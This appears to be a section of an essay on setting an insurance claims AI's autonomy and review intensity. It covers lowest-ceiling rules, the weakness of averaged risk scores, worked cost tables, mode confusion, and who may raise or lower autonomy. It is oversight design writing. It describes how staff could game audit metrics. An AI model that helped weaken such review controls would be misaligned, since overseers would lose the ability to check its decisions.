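Suppose that in one month the insurer's new model passes its comparison with the old one, the cost of a wrong decision rises from $400 to $1,200, and two of the six reviewers leave. The first change is a reason to give the AI more freedom. The second is a reason to review more of its decisions, and the third leaves fewer people to review them. The head of claims needs a rule for combining these changes, preferably one the insurer agreed on in advance.

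### The lowest ceiling applies

A workable rule has two steps:

1. Risk, data sensitivity, model status, incidents and human skill each set an autonomy ceiling for a given action, and the lowest ceiling applies.
2. Intensity is then the largest volume of work that review capacity and the budget can support at that level of autonomy.

This is a proposal. The case for it rests on reasoning and on similar rules in other fields, not on trials.

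Suppose the insurer uses three levels. At "suggest", the AI drafts, and staff decide and act. At "approve", the AI acts once a person approves the action. At "audit", the AI acts alone, and an auditor later checks a sample of the results.

| Consideration | Paying windscreen claims | Emailing injury claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Audit | Approve |
| Data sensitivity | Audit | Approve |
| Model status | Audit | Audit |
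| Incidents | Audit | Suggest |
| Human skill | Audit | Audit |
| Level that applies | Audit | Suggest |

The incident ceiling on emails comes from the misdirected medical report. That ceiling goes up once the insurer's fix has passed its test, but emails move only to "approve" because the risk and data ceilings still limit them to that level. They would stay there even if a new model had a perfect record.

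Safin and Balta point out that the law can also reserve a decision for people, and nobody at the insurer can raise that ceiling. When one of the insurer's own ceilings blocks useful work, Safin and Balta suggest reducing what the AI can do. For example, the AI could save payments as pending entries that staff can cancel before any money moves. Mistakes would then be easier to undo, which may justify a higher ceiling.

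The "approve" level is no safeguard once reviewers can no longer judge a claim. The ceiling for skill should then be "suggest", with the remaining experts deciding each claim before they see the AI's draft, or the AI should not handle those claims at all.

Review capacity and budget come second so that a shortage of reviewers can't justify letting the AI act alone. Wang and Rachev's rule, which lets more cases through unreviewed as the queue grows, can still apply to reviews that are worthwhile but optional.

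### Why one combined score is risky

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a single score instead. An AI model, with help from people where it is uncertain, rates an action from 0 to 1 on each dimension of risk. The score is a weighted average of these ratings, scaled to 0–100. In their sample thresholds, actions scoring below 30 go ahead automatically and those above 60 go to a person. This lets a company with dozens of agents compare very different tasks and use one set of thresholds for all of them.

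Averaging scores is dangerous because a good score can offset a bad one. Suppose the insurer scores a proposal to let the AI email medical records on five equally weighted considerations, with higher scores meaning more concern. It assigns 100 for data sensitivity, 20 for risk of error, 10 each for model status and recent incidents, and 60 for cost, for an average of 40. A cheaper model then cuts the cost score to 5, which lowers the average to 29 and qualifies the emails for automatic approval, even though a leak is as likely and as harmful as before.

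Cost was added to AURA for this example, but any low rating can dilute a high one in the same way. Satta Chiris and Mishra recognise this, so they also measure how unevenly the risk is spread and recommend a targeted review when the average is low but one or two ratings dominate. The emails would score about 72 out of 100 on their optional concentration scale. A company would catch the problem if it checked this score as well as the average, but not if it applied only the sample thresholds.

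Liu and colleagues avoid this by putting a system in the top tier if any one rating is high. In their example, a decision-support system averages 1.42, below their cut-off of 1.5 for medium risk, but its high rating for regulated data puts it in the top tier. They acknowledge that this may seem too restrictive and could discourage useful products, such as the voice technology that Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards. This is persuasive as long as systems in the top tier face more safeguards rather than a ban.

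US government computer security has a similar rule, the high-water mark. Assessors rate a system as low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the highest rating becomes the rating for the whole system. In Clayton State University's *fips 199*, a system with one low, one moderate and one high rating is rated high overall.

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets rules for the most sensitive US government systems, rejects this approach. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) keeps the three ratings separate, because this matches safeguards to the actual risk and leaves less to adjust afterwards. For example, a system that must never go down may hold no secrets. The insurer can meet this objection by setting ceilings for each action, as in the table above, and recording all five, so that a data problem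 leads to a data safeguard. But it still needs a yes or no for each permission, such as whether the AI can send the email alone.

More seriously, the lowest-ceiling rule doesn't account for risks that add up. A new model, an error rate just under its limit and nearly overloaded reviewers might not lower any ceiling, though together they are worrying. A combined score would rise in this case, so the insurer could keep one as an extra warning that can lower a setting or prompt an audit, but never raise a setting.

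False alarms add up too. If each of the five considerations has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, at least one will occur in about 23% of months. Narrow ceilings make each false alarm less disruptive.

### Working the example to a decision

Now that an error costs $1,200, groups A, B and C all need review, which is 45% of claims. The four remaining reviewers can check 200 a day. If the review rule is binding, the most the workflow can accept is:

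200 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 444 claims a day

A $600 daily cap on model spending would pay for 1,200 claims, so review capacity sets the limit. At a more sustainable 90% of that capacity, the limit is 400 claims a day.

Both figures are based on the AI taking an even mix of claims. But group D claims need no review, so the AI could settle all 550 of them and take 180 riskier claims, for a total of 730. If the insurer has to reduce intake, it should hold back risky claims rather than the easy ones.

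The table compares the choices for all 1,000 claims that arrive each day, with reviewers working at no more than 90% of capacity. It assumes, as before, that deciding a claim by hand costs $25 and that staff get 1% of those decisions wrong. It leaves out rework and the AI vendor's bill.

| Choice | Reviews a day | Staff and automated checks | Escaped errors | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI takes an even mix of 400 claims, and staff decide 600 | 180 | $16,200 | $10,752 | $26,952 |
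| The AI takes group D and 180 group C claims, and staff decide 270 | 180 | $7,950 | $6,288 | $14,238 |
| Ten reviewers check groups A, B and C | 450 | $3,000 | $8,880 | $11,880 |
| Four reviewers check group A and any claims that an automated check flags in the other groups | 150 | $1,380 | $10,560 | $11,940 |
| Four reviewers check the 180 riskiest claims, and the insurer accepts the higher risk | 180 | $1,200 | $12,912 | $14,112 |

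The first choice needs 24 more claims handlers. The second lets the fewest errors through but needs 11 more handlers than there are now. Hiring six reviewers would cost much less, but they would need about six weeks of training before they could approve anything.

The automated check costs almost the same in total as ten reviewers, and the insurer can use it immediately if it has already passed tests on claims that auditors found to be wrong. It satisfies a binding review rule only if the head of claims has decided that a tested check counts as a review. Counting it as one is reasonable for most claims in groups B and C, but a person should still confirm every refusal of an injury claim.

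Accepting the higher risk means skipping 270 worthwhile reviews a day, which adds $4,032 a day in losses, or about $15 for each skipped claim. If those claims waited for a reviewer instead, 8,100 would be waiting after six weeks. For a dented car door, a $15 expected loss is probably better than a delay of several weeks.

The insurer should therefore start using the automated check now and hire three reviewers. Seven people could review all claims in groups A and B, plus those the check flags in groups C and D, using 83% of their working time. The total would fall to $10,794 a day, lower than for any choice in the table. If the check hasn't passed its tests, the head of claims should accept the higher risk in writing for six weeks, except for injury refusals.

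The new model's good result removes the model-status ceiling but changes none of this, because the risk ceiling is lower and still requires the reviews.

### The seven triggers compared

The last column shows who makes the first move. Restoring autonomy is a separate decision.

| Trigger | Signal | Setting that moves | Usual direction | Speed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Audited error rate, cost per error, reversibility | Autonomy | Down | Within a week | Software, at a threshold the head of claims has set |
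| Data sensitivity | New data, permission or recipient | Autonomy | Down | Before the change takes effect | Data protection officer |
| Reviewer capacity | Planned utilisation, share of planted errors caught | Intensity | Down, unless reviewers join | Same day | Leader of the review team |
| Budget | Cost per correct case | Intensity | Up or down | Monthly or quarterly | Head of claims |
| Model or vendor | New version, changed answers to test claims | Autonomy | Down, then up in stages | At the switch | Software |
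| Incidents | One serious incident or near miss | Autonomy | Down or stopped | Within minutes | Any claims handler |
| Human skill | Quarterly test without the AI | Autonomy, and intensity if claims go back to staff | Down | Within a month of the test | Head of claims |

### The case against frequent changes

With seven triggers and several types of claim, the settings could change every week or two. People may then lose track of which rules are in force and act on a mistaken belief about what the system is set to do. Aviation researchers call this mode confusion.

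In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its autopilot could descend either at a chosen angle or at a chosen vertical speed, and the display looked much the same in both modes. Investigators thought the crew probably wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute, while the autopilot was set to descend at 3,300 feet a minute. A year earlier, the pilots of an Interflug A310 over Moscow had struggled against their autopilot for more than six minutes. The aircraft stalled four times before they regained control.

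Claims handlers have far more time than pilots, and the insurer can hold a payment for a day, but the same confusion is possible. Suppose a handler leaves a suspicious injury payment alone, believing that a reviewer still has to approve it. If the insurer raised the AI to "audit" last week, the payment goes out. The opposite mistake is less dangerous, because if the insurer has lowered the AI to "approve" without the handler knowing, the software still holds the payment. People therefore need more warning of a rise in autonomy than of a cut.

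Changes also take time to learn. If four reviewers each need half an hour to learn a new rule, the insurer loses about 12 reviews. That is about 1% of a week's capacity but 6% of a day's, so it is practical to change the rules weekly but not daily.

Staff may also manipulate the metric. A team that wants to keep its permissions could give the auditor easy claims or record the AI's errors as customers' misunderstandings. Bara (2026) concedes that people will get around the rules in *HAIF*, a framework for teams that work with AI, wherever the organisation rewards speed over correctness.

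These objections are good reasons to limit how often settings change, and there are four practical ways to do it.

The first is to have few levels. Zheng and colleagues argue that reviewers apply an overly complex scale inconsistently or ignore it. They use five levels, but the insurer's three are easier to remember.

Second, the current level should be visible to everyone who works on a claim, for example in a banner at the top of the file. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) treats autonomy as a decision that the team records for each type of work, keeping earlier versions. It gives the example of a team that lets an agent install routine software updates alone but requires a person to approve the agent's plan before it changes the login system.

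Third, autonomy should rise only after a minimum period at each tier. Bara recommends 3 work cycles at the lowest tier, 5 at the next and 8 at the third. With two-week cycles, an AI would take at least 32 weeks to reach the top. He describes these numbers as estimates that still need testing, and the number of cases matters more than the number of weeks. The insurer could also raise autonomy only on the first working day of a month, so that staff would know a change on any other day was a cut.

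Independent audits make the metric harder to manipulate. The auditor should choose the claims at random and decide what counts as an error. Minimum waiting periods should never delay a reduction in what the system does or how freely it acts.

### Who may lower autonomy and who may raise it

Anyone who works with the AI should be able to lower its autonomy at once. Bara lets any team member do so without formal approval, even if the only reason is that the team has too little capacity to check the AI's work. Software can also lower autonomy automatically. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for monitoring coding agents, would lower an agent's level for one type of task when a measure passes its threshold, for example after a model upgrade.

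Some of these cuts will be mistakes, and a handler who dislikes the AI might stop it too readily. The insurer can limit the harm by having the head of claims review each cut within one working day. The insurer shouldn't penalise people for honest mistakes, or they will hesitate when a cut is urgent.

Raising an AI system's autonomy should require evidence and a named person's decision. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gets more autonomy in a skill only after it has proved competent at that skill and a human has authorised the change on record.

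The insurer also has to define what counts as a rise. Otherwise, a manager could avoid the promotion test by leaving the official level alone and increasing the AI's payment limit from $500 to $600, then to $700. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prevents this by applying the test to any change that would let an agent carry out even one consequential request it couldn't carry out before.

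So far, the head of claims has been the one who restores the insurer's settings. That is a problem if the insurer judges the head of claims by how many claims the department settles. Suppose the insurer can review all of groups A, B and C, and the head of claims drops the review of group C. This saves 200 reviews a day and immediately raises output. About 1.4 more errors escape each day, costing $1,680, but a weekly audit of 100 claims would find only about one of them every seven weeks. The head of claims would therefore benefit from the higher output well before anyone was likely to trace the harm to the dropped review.

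It would help if the insurer required a second signature for every increase in autonomy, from someone whose pay and targets don't depend on output. Similarly, Narayanan and Nagaraj have the head of the business line rate an agent's potential impact, but require the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign. A small firm without a risk officer could ask a manager from another department to sign.

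The second person may be biased the other way, since a risk officer takes the blame for incidents but rarely for delays. The insurer should therefore require a written answer within, say, two weeks, and consider claimants' waiting times when it judges the risk officer's work.
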